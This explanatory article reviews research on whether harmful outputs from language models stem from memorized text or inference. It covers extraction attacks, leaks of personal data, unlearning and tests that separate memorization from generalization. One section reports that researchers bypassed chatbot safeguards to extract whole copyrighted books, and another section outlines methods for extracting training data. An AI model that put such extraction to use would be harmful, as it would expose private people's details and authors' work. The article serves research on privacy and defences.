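# Does It Matter Whether a Dangerous AI Capability Comes from Memorization or Reasoning?

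## Memorization, inference and the harms that follow from each

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can cause harm with information in two ways. It may reproduce something it stored during training, such as a private phone number or a page from a hazardous technical text. Or it may work out something that its training data never stated, such as the real name behind a pseudonymous account. Researchers call storing information *memorization* and working out new information *inference* or, more loosely, reasoning. Early research on privacy in machine learning dealt mainly with memorization, as Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. Research on what models can infer has developed alongside it, often with different assumptions about who the attacker is.

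### How a model comes to hold information

Developers build a model by training it on a very large body of text, called the *training data*, which includes web pages, books and computer code. They cut the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token slightly more probable. The procedure does not save documents separately. Anything the model retains is held in its weights, which take up far less space than the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model whose weights take up about 32 gigabytes on disk and whose training text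 took up about 7 terabytes, more than two hundred times as much.

Language model training usually runs in stages. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of what these models memorize, describes three: pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses, and a final stage that uses ratings of the model's answers to steer it towards what people prefer. The later stages can include conversations with users, so someone who asks a chatbot to help answer a letter may put a name and address into the next model's training data.

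To use the finished model, a person writes a *prompt*, and the operator's software may add other text, such as documents or search results. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The weights do not change. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it will produce all 50 in order only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). For 100 tokens, the figure is about 0.003%. A model that often reproduces a long passage must therefore be nearly certain of almost every token in it. If the passage is from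 the training text, this almost always means that the weights store it.

### What the terms mean

*Memorization* is the storage of particular training data in a model's weights, whether or not it ever appears in an output. *Extraction* is getting the model to output training data that it has memorized. People often use the two words interchangeably, but Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, as a fact about the model, from extraction, as a fact about its outputs. A failed attempt at extraction does not prove that the text is absent, because a model can hold text that nobody has yet managed to extract. A match between an output and a book is also not always extraction. If a user types the opening sentence of a novel and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so whether or not it was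 trained on the novel. Partly for this reason, researchers conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens before they call it extraction.

Blocking certain outputs makes memorized content harder to extract but does not remove it from the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the block.

*Stored knowledge* is broader than memorized text. It covers the facts a model can state, in any wording, without being given them. A model can state that birds fly without having memorized any particular sentence about birds, because thousands of sentences in its training data contained that fact.

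*Inference* means reaching a conclusion that was not stored, using the prompt, search results or other stored facts. It depends on *generalization*, which is performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model that can correctly add two numbers without ever having seen their sum. Even when the training data did contain a question and its answer, such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a correct reply may not come from memory of that record, since a competent model could calculate it. They therefore count information about a record as unintended memorization only if a good general model of such data would not already supply it.

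Hartmann and colleagues concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorization and generalization. They define memorization roughly as learning that involves little generalization, and they place examples along a scale. Repeating a fact seen in training takes no generalization, imitating an author's style takes some, and writing a new story takes a great deal.

The terminology can also confuse readers, because "inference" has several meanings. Engineers use it for any running of a trained model. A "membership inference attack" tests whether a given record was in the training data, so it is largely a test for traces of memorization. "Attribute inference" once meant filling in a missing field of a training record. In most recent work on language models, including that of Makhlouf and colleagues, it means deducing a personal trait, such as location or income, from text in which the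 person did not state it.

### Four sources of a harmful answer

A harmful answer can come from text stored word for word, a fact stored in any wording, several stored facts that the model combines, or material that reaches the model only at run time. Two invented examples show the difference: a medical condition that a woman named Marta keeps private, and a technical manual that would help someone produce a dangerous substance. For each origin, it helps to state a *threat model*: who the attacker is, what they can access, what they want and who is harmed.

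Suppose a web crawler copied a letter in which Marta gives her name, phone number and diagnosis, and the model memorized it word for word. A user who enters the first lines of the letter may receive the rest, and the same is true of a page from the manual. An attacker has to enter something that triggers the passage, often the words just before it, though an innocent user can also do this by accident. Only people whose details are in the training data can lose their privacy this way.

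Deleting a record is most likely to work here, because developers can retrain the model without the letter. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes two limits. Finding every copy of a piece of personal data in a huge collection is hard. And a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could still produce the deleted one, though with a lower probability.

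**A model may store a fact independently of its wording.** Suppose that a local newspaper, a fundraising page and a forum each mentioned Marta's diagnosis in different words. The attacker could then get the diagnosis by asking a plain question that names her, without knowing the opening of any document. Similarly, a model could explain the manual's process in new sentences because many texts described it. The people at risk are still those described in the training data. Deleting one record achieves little while the others remain, so developers would have to find every statement of the fact, however it is phrased.

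**A conclusion combined from stored facts.** In this case, no document mentions Marta's diagnosis. One page lists her as a member of a patients' association, and another says that the association admits only people with a certain condition. Hartmann and colleagues give a harmless example with the same structure. A model that has read that A is a student of B, and that B is a professor at a certain university, can say where A studies. In the hazardous example, the equivalent would be developers removing the manual and every direct statement of its key fact, but leaving textbooks and laboratory descriptions that together imply it.

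Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can recover a fact from hints of this kind. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements giving the distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements gave the city's real name. Afterwards, without any of the distances in the prompt, the models could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex hidden facts.

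In that experiment, the model combined the facts during training. Models can also combine facts while answering, but they were long weak at doing so without writing out intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts they had been taught, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used only real facts, in questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given some meaningless filler text to process first, correctly answered 60% and 34%. Evaluators could almost have ignored GPT-4's ability to combine facts without written steps, but they can no longer ignore this ability in models,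 although a model allowed to write out its steps does not need it.

The attacker again supplies only a question. But the people at risk now include those who never disclosed the sensitive fact anywhere, as long as the training data contain enough fragments about them. Because no single record contains the conclusion, developers would have to remove some of the premises, which may be harmless and useful. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a school chemistry curriculum, which contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules but which few people would want removed from a model.

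**A conclusion drawn from material supplied at run time.** Marta may not appear in the training data at all. An attacker pastes in posts that she wrote under a pseudonym, about tiredness, appointments and a change of diet, and asks what condition the writer probably has. Small clues can reveal a lot. For example, a mention of a "hook turn" in traffic points to Melbourne. Anyone whose writing the attacker can get is exposed. If the model has a search tool, the attacker doesn't even need to collect the text. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows an example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment embedded in a web page's code. Some services ask for this sort of detail in security questions.

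In the case of the manual, the user might have part of a technical document and ask the model to explain the rest. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism with animals. Suppose a model has forgotten the concept of a tiger but still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean, which it needs to know to recognize a zebra. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model will reason about tigers as before. Deleting a record from the training data does not help Marta, since there was no record to delete, and it does little to stop a user who supplies the missing information.

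This last example still depends on stored knowledge. The model can infer a diagnosis from Marta's posts only because it has learned some medicine, though it has no stored facts about Marta herself.

| Origin of the answer | Whose privacy is at risk | What the attacker supplies | What deleting a record does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored word for word | People whose details are in the training data | Often the words before the passage | Helps, if developers find every copy |
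| Fact stored in any wording | People whom the training data describe | A name and a question | Helps only if every statement of the fact goes |
| Conclusion from stored facts | People about whom the training data hold enough fragments | A question | Helps only if enough of the premises go |
| Conclusion from supplied material | Anyone with text or traces within reach | The material, or a target for a search tool | Little or nothing |

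The second column applies only to private facts. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) distinguishes a model disclosing information about people whose data was unintentionally included in its training set from malicious people using a model to acquire hazardous knowledge easily. A dangerous substance can harm people who appear in no data set, whether the model memorized its answer or inferred it. However, the amount an attacker must already know varies. Someone who can type out half a page of the manual probably owns it and gains little from the other half. Someone who asks a plain question and gets a clear explanation may gain a great deal, as may someone who uses the model to understand a document they could not have understood alone.

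Researchers have studied these cases unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They assigned 48.4% to the leakage of training data, 5.8% to the inference of personal attributes and 0.2% to the gathering of scattered public details about a person. Most of the rest concerned the exposure of users' chats through providers. They consider this a misallocation. The counts suggest that tested defences are likely to be scarcer for inference and gathering than for leakage, though they do not establish which harms are more common.

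### Four questions in one

Whether it matters that a dangerous capability comes from memorization or from reasoning is really four questions, and the answers need not agree.

1. Does the origin change how bad the harm is? Marta suffers the same exposure whether a model recites her letter or deduces her diagnosis, and even a wrong deduction can hurt her. The number of people within reach, the cost of each attempt and the reliability of the answer may nevertheless differ.

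2. Which protection works? Developers can act on the training data, on the weights, on what goes into the model or on what comes out. A measure that removes the source of one answer may leave another route to the same answer open.

3. What evidence is needed? Hartmann and colleagues observe that a correct answer to a factual question does not reveal whether the model had memorized it, reasoned its way to it or made a lucky invention. An evaluator who asserts any of these has to rule out the others.

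4. Who can be held responsible? The developer chose the training data, but a user may have supplied the decisive premise, and a third party may have published it for good reasons. Shumailov and colleagues ask who should answer for a malicious conclusion that follows from a small, benign fact, and compare the problem to the old dispute over whether blame for an act belongs to the person who carries it out, the one who orders it, or the maker of the tool.

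## Extracting memorized text and personal data from models

Text stored word for word is the easiest to test for of the four sources of a harmful answer, because anyone with the original can compare it with the model's output. Researchers have made this comparison since 2020, first with snippets of web text and contact details and more recently with whole novels.

### The standard test

Researchers take a passage they know was in the training data and split it in two. They give the model the first part, the *prefix*, and compare its continuation with the second part, the *suffix*. With Marta's letter, the prefix might be the greeting and opening lines, and the suffix the lines with her phone number and diagnosis. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually split a 100-token passage into halves of 50 tokens, about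 38 English words each, and count a success only if the model reproduces the second half exactly. They can repeat the test on thousands of passages to estimate what share of the training data a model will reproduce.

Whether a model reproduces memorized text depends heavily on how the software picks each token. The simplest rule, *greedy decoding*, always takes the most probable token, so a given prefix always leads to the same continuation. This gives the test a yes-or-no result, which can be misleading. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's greedy continuation of the start of the passage differed slightly from the book, so it failed the exact test. But the exact continuation had a probability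 of 14.3%, so the model will produce Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as it more typically does.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. Suppose that one sample reproduces the suffix with probability q. It fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

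1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an attacker has a one-in-a-hundred chance of extracting a passage on each attempt (q = 0.01), a hundred attempts (n = 100) give about a 63% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that n must be at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) for a chance of success p. For a 95% chance, that means 299 attempts when q is 0.01 and 2,995 when q is 0.001. The attempts can come from different people, so if many users of a popular service enter the same prefix, a leak that is unlikely for each of them can be likely overall.

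A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely it is to produce a suffix without sampling, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. Outsiders usually have less access. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) report in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude gave no token probabilities, while Google's Gemini gave those of the 20 most likely tokens. They propose measuring risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. A service meets their standard at level b if an attacker who can only send prompts needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected string, so level 10 means at least 1,024 queries. They also distinguish *targeted* extraction, where the attacker wants a particular passage, such as the one containing Marta's diagnosis, from *untargeted* extraction,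 where any training text will do, as when someone collects phone numbers for a fraud scheme.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that even a 10⁻²⁷ probability of generating a book passage can be evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized it, because comparable text from outside the training data has an even lower probability. No attacker could draw enough samples to see such an unlikely passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. Comparing extractable text fairly with text from outside the training data is a separate problem, which figures in the 2026 dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper to which Cooper replied.

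### Early results, 2020 to 2023

Later work builds on the methods of the first studies, although the models they tested are long out of date. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-2. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), they chose GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released its training text but had gathered it from public sources, so they could check their findings by hand and without an ethical problem.

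The researchers generated many samples from GPT-2 without targeting a particular passage. They removed duplicates, ranked the rest by how confidently the model had predicted them, and looked for the top candidates in the training data. The first version of the attack yielded nine confirmed cases of memorization. They found many more once they started the samples with snippets of web text and compared GPT-2's confidence with that of other models. A sentence that several models predict confidently is probably just common, but if only one model does, that model is more likely to have memorized it.

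Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) then found, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, that a model emits more of its training text when the model is larger, the training data contains more copies of the passage, or the prompt is longer. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in the number of copies, for example, added about the same amount of emitted text. Testers who use short prompts can therefore miss text that longer ones would bring out.

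These were models that anyone could download. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) also tested a commercial product, ChatGPT. They showed that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training data across a range of models, and they made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. The training that made the underlying model a well-behaved chatbot had hidden the memorized text without removing it. A later version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

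Researchers also began to study personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a particular person, such as a name, address or phone number. Lukas and colleagues (2023) classified the attacks and tested defences in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, writing that some leakage persisted despite the defences and that it grew with duplication and model size.

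### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025, companies had added several protections to their chatbots, including refusal training and output filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could still extract long passages of thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, from four models since superseded by newer versions. They supplied only a sentence or two from the beginning of each book and asked the model to continue, often hundreds of times. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

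These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

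The researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. Most other attempts yielded 10% of a book or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words. No model got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, or of a novel the researchers had added as a check, which was published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models had been collected.

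The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report the single best run, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. Each figure is a loose lower bound. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appear in the same order as in the book, and most runs began at the first page and continued until the model refused, wrote that the book was finished, or ran out of its allotted queries. GPT-4.1 refused at the end of chapter one. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the opening of each chapter and repeated refused requests, so the 4.0% partly reflects where the refusal occurred.

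GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* scored zero, yet the text had the right characters in the right scene, with a pale figure stepping out of the trees towards a young knight. The model had evidently retained the events of the book and retold them in new words. That may raise a separate copyright question for an author, one of several that courts are now considering. For a private person, it can matter little whether a model copies or paraphrases, since a paraphrase of Marta's letter would reveal her diagnosis just as well.

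Extracting the children's novel cost $120, which is more than the price of a copy, and there are easier ways to pirate one. Books are useful for this test because researchers can check the output against a known text. The experiment shows that commercial models can store very long texts almost word for word, and that the protections used in 2025 did not reliably prevent extraction. It provides little evidence about how often a model would reproduce a private letter, because few letters exist in as many copies as *Harry Potter*.

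### Copies with small differences

The standard test also requires an exact match, so a single misplaced comma counts as a failure to reproduce the text. This strictness is right for phone numbers, since one wrong digit makes the number useless or someone else's, but it understates the danger when a model reproduces a letter or a technical manual.

Cooper and colleagues measured *near-verbatim* extraction, in which a continuation counts if inserting, deleting or replacing up to five tokens would turn it into the true suffix. This is hard to measure because there are so many possible variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, two replacements in a 50-token suffix alone allow more than a trillion. Estimating the variants' combined probability by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

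Their shortcut works because a model is likely to reproduce a long passage only if it gives each token a high probability on average. Even a 0.1% chance of producing a 50-token suffix requires an average of about 87% per token (0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87, as a geometric mean). The program builds continuations one token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a near-exact copy, because the program may drop some close variants but counts none wrongly. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage that had a 14.3% chance of being reproduced exactly, the chance of a near-exact copy was at least 71.6%.

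They then tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The standard greedy test with exact matching found 0.61% of them extractable. Counting every passage with at least a 0.1% chance of being reproduced exactly raised this to 1.42%, and allowing five edits raised it to 2.57%, more than four times the standard result. The rate for articles written after the model's training stayed close to zero under every method, so the looser rule was probably not just counting coincidental matches.

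The gap also grows with model size. With the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, 76 passages from *Gatsby* qualified only when the researchers allowed edits. With the 70-billion-weight version, 1,606 did, and four-fifths of these had no chance of coming out exactly. Many of the edits were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash.

### Phone numbers, emails and birthdays

Memorization of personal details is harder to measure than memorization of books because the details are short. A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore checked every result against the training data. They used seven open models, with between 70 million and 6 billion weights, whose training text included the emails of Enron, an American energy company. They compiled a list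 of 86,689 real email addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers from those emails, sent each model 5,000 prompts at a time, and counted how many items on the list it produced.

Most of what looked like personal data was invented. With prompts like the one above, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, of which 27 were on the list. Its *precision*, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, was therefore under 2%. The true figure could be higher because the list covered only Enron, and some of the other addresses may have been real and come from elsewhere in the training data. Even so, an attacker without a list to check against would have trouble telling which addresses were real.

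Larger models leaked more, and a larger share of what they wrote was real. When prompted with only a blank email header, a Pythia model with 160 million weights produced 6 real addresses per run, and one about nine times larger produced 263. GPT-J, the largest of the seven, produced 374, with a precision of 7.5%. Giving GPT-J the opening words of real emails raised the number of addresses only to 413, but more than doubled the number of phone numbers, from 76 to 180. An attacker who isn't after specific people's data therefore needs to know almost nothing about the training data.

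Luo and colleagues reached a more reassuring result. They tested three older multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages, using the 100 tokens before each item as the prompt. The largest model completed about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt made the answer easy to infer, for example by including the person's name and employer or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they excluded prompts with such clues, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. They concluded that earlier studies overstated how much personal data models memorize.

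But GPT-J still produced hundreds of real addresses from a blank header, which gives no clues about any particular person. Some of these may be guesses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a dot and a surname. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge this but count them anyway, because a real person's contact details are revealed either way. GPT-J also produced phone numbers, which are harder to guess from a pattern. Repetition probably explains why these results differ from Luo and colleagues'. An Enron employee's signature might appear in hundreds of messages and quoted replies, while an address on an ordinary web page might appear only a few times. If so, Luo and colleagues' result applies to most people, but not to those whose details, like the Enron employees', have been copied many times.

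Public figures belong to the second group. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, asked Meta's Llama 3.2 about 28 of them, including actors, politicians, technology executives and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. The model gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Consistency is weaker evidence than a check against the training data, because a model can repeat the same made-up answer. If even some of the home addresses were right, the finding is worrying for the judges, who have faced a sharp rise in death threats. The attacker needs only a name and a question, so these answers may come from facts stored in many wordings as well as from memorized text.

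### Which records are at risk

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Sequences that are repeated often are much more likely to be memorized. Over all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 0.2% (3 out of 1,806) of the Enron addresses that occurred once in the training data and 26.9% (1,191 out of 4,422) of those that occurred 50 times or more. The rate hardly changed up to about 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. This is why developers remove duplicate passages before training, although a signature repeated in otherwise different emails is harder to catch than a copied page.

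Whether a model memorizes text depends on the content as well as the number of copies. A model is less likely to memorize a token it can work out from the rest of the text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, showed this by fine-tuning models on invented job applications, in which each applicant's portal number followed from other details in the file by a hidden rule. The models learned easy rules and memorized almost none of those numbers, but when the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized each number by linking it to the applicant's name. Real phone numbers and patient identifiers are like the numbers with hard rules, since a model can't work them out from the rest of the text.

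*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a similar effect with planted secrets. The researchers fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, some of which ended in a four-digit code that the finished version had to include. When the rough draft contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not later produce it from a draft without it, even after many repetitions. When the researchers blanked out the code in the draft, the models had to predict it from the rest of the email, and a few repetitions could be enough for them to memorize it. A secret that appeared a few times near the end of training could also leave a stronger trace than one that appeared more often near the beginning. The number of copies is therefore only a rough guide to the risk, especially in fine-tuning.

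So the records most at risk contain something arbitrary that appears in many places. A page that stays online for years adds to the risk because it is more likely to be copied to other sites and collected for more than one training set. Taking it down protects people from future models, but existing models keep what they stored. Ha and colleagues design their defence for cases where a person's details are gone from the internet and public records but a model can still supply them. Other defences have limits too. Differential privacy, for instance, mathematically restricts how much any one record can change what a trained model does, but Liu and colleagues prove that this does not by itself bound the risk of extraction.

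Extraction can recover only what was in the training data, so the harm it does depends on where those data came from. If Marta's letter is still on a public website, the model adds a second way to find it, though a search engine might be faster. Extraction does more harm if the letter has been taken down or was never public. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patient records and lets outsiders query it may expose details they could get nowhere else.

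## Telling memorized text from text a model could have produced anyway

An extraction test compares a model's output with a known original, but a match does not by itself prove that the model memorized that original. Suppose a researcher enters the middle of Marta's letter and the model finishes it with "Thank you for your help. I look forward to hearing from you." If the letter ends that way, the test records a successful extraction. But thousands of other letters end that way, so a model trained without Marta's could have written the same two sentences.

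### How a match can mislead

A model can sometimes continue a document word for word because the text is common. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a search for training documents that a small model, OLMo-2-1B, could continue this way. Many were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on so many pages that a match is no evidence about any particular copy. Other text is predictable even when it is rare, because what comes before determines what follows. For example, a model can continue a long list of Roman numerals whether or not that list was in its training data.

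The prompt can also give the answer away, as when a user tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B repeated passages from its training data and passages from elsewhere at essentially the same rate. Subtler methods can fail in the same way. One published method treats a sentence as memorized if a search finds a shorter string of tokens that makes the model output it. The method worked on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But it worked equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended, so it can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though the model may well have done so.

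### Length and comparison

Researchers guard against coincidence mainly by requiring long matches. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 English words. Each additional word multiplies the possible continuations, so an accidental match quickly becomes less likely. If a good model had a 70% chance of guessing each token of an unfamiliar passage, it would get 10 tokens in a row right about 3% of the time, but 50 in a row only about once in 56 million attempts.

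To measure the difference, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training data ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it ended. The model could not have memorized the newer passages, so any match there is a false positive. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so false positives account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to contain older text.

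The short suffixes produced ten times as many matches but weaker evidence of memorization. The researchers also ran a version of the test that used the probability of each suffix, with a threshold that only about 0.1% of newer passages would pass. After subtracting those false positives, they could classify 2.64% of the older passages as memorized using 50-token suffixes, but only 1.06% using 10-token suffixes.

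Requiring longer passages does not help with a software licence, which is long and common, or with a prompt that contains the whole passage. Comparing the training passages with similar text written too recently to be in the training data is a more general safeguard. If something other than memorization makes the training passages easy to produce, it should make the newer passages easy to produce too. The threshold for counting a passage as memorized then rises, and the training passages no longer exceed it.

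The comparison is more reliable when the two sets of text are closely matched. To test Llama 3.1 70B on novels, Cooper and colleagues paired each book with one that the same author published after the model's training. They first removed some quotations, because the newer *Hunger Games* novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably been trained on. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although an attacker could extract only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 queries. It had memorized almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data. Some texts can't be matched this closely. Because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, a researcher would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with other mysteries and disclose that. For Marta's letter, the best comparison would be letters on similar subjects written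 after the model was trained.

### Training a model without the text

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed a passage is to train another model without it. *Counterfactual memorization*, a measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns this idea into a number. For a passage x,

memorization of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

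Researchers average over several models because training involves chance, and two models can perform differently on x for reasons unrelated to x. Suppose performance is the probability of producing the next words of Marta's letter. If models trained with the letter give her phone number an average probability of 60%, and models trained without it give almost zero, the phone number's score is close to 0.6. If the two groups give the letter's polite closing 30% and 29%, its score is 0.01.

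Measuring this is impractical for large models because each passage needs a separate model trained without it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, made the measurement for just 50 passages, which took 50 retrained models for each repetition of the experiment. Their models had only 124 million weights. Retraining a commercial model even once would be a major expense, and outsiders don't have the training data.

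Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, made the experiment practical by removing many passages at once. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found 151,598 documents for which it could produce the second 25 tokens from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages.

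The passages seem to have survived mainly because the deletion missed near-duplicates of them. The researchers picked some of the surviving passages at random, searched the remaining data, and found near-duplicates each time. When they deleted much more aggressively, removing any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% of the passages survived. These were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a distinctive passage, although the paper's title might suggest that models often produce existing text on their own.

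They also showed that a model can produce a text word for word after fine-tuning on only damaged copies of it. They used a text too recent to have been in the model's earlier training data. Even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original when random tokens had replaced half the tokens in each copy.

Cooper and colleagues argue that such results don't make extraction unreliable evidence of memorization, because a model trained on a near-copy has in practice been trained on the text. That seems right, but it also exposes a weakness in the counterfactual measure. Suppose a newspaper reprinted Marta's letter with a few commas changed. A model trained without the original would still produce her phone number, so the original's score would be close to zero. The score would correctly show that deleting the original makes no difference, but the model would still hold Marta's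 phone number.

### A cheaper test

Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that needs only the model itself and a sample of text like its training data. They call it *prior-aware memorization*. For a prefix p and a suffix s, it asks for two things:

1. P(s|p), the probability that the model produces the suffix after its own prefix, must be above a threshold m.
2. The ratio of P(s|p) to P(s) must be above a threshold n, where P(s) is the probability of the suffix after prefixes in general.

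Researchers estimate P(s), the probability of a suffix regardless of what comes before it, by putting thousands of random prefixes from the training data in front of the suffix and averaging the probabilities the model gives it. If the suffix is likely after many different prefixes, it is common, and the model's reproducing it after the original prefix is weak evidence of memorization.

Suppose a web page about gardening ends with "All rights reserved", and the model gives those words a probability of 5% after the text of the page. It also gives Marta's phone number a probability of 5% after the opening of her letter. With m at 1%, both pass the first condition. After random prefixes, "All rights reserved" has an average probability of 1%, because many web pages end with it, while the phone number averages one in ten million. The ratios are therefore 5 and 500,000, so with n at 100, only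 the phone number counts as memorized.

In the experiment with 50 passages, the ratio and the counterfactual score tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers therefore recommend using the ratio to rank passages, but not to replace the counterfactual score.

They then applied it to two families of older open models, Meta's Llama and OPT. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The 90% figure is for four-token names of people, places and organizations, many of them famous, so it isn't the error rate of studies that use the 50-token minimum. More surprisingly, in a test with 50-token suffixes on passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% of those that would count as memorized under a standard test also failed.

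The result depends on where the researchers put the threshold n. They recalculated it for each model using text known to be easy to predict, but this does not guarantee a particular false positive rate. They tested only models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, because that training would distort the estimate of P(s). The test covers only passages the researcher already has, so it does not put an upper bound on what an attacker could extract with cleverer prompts.

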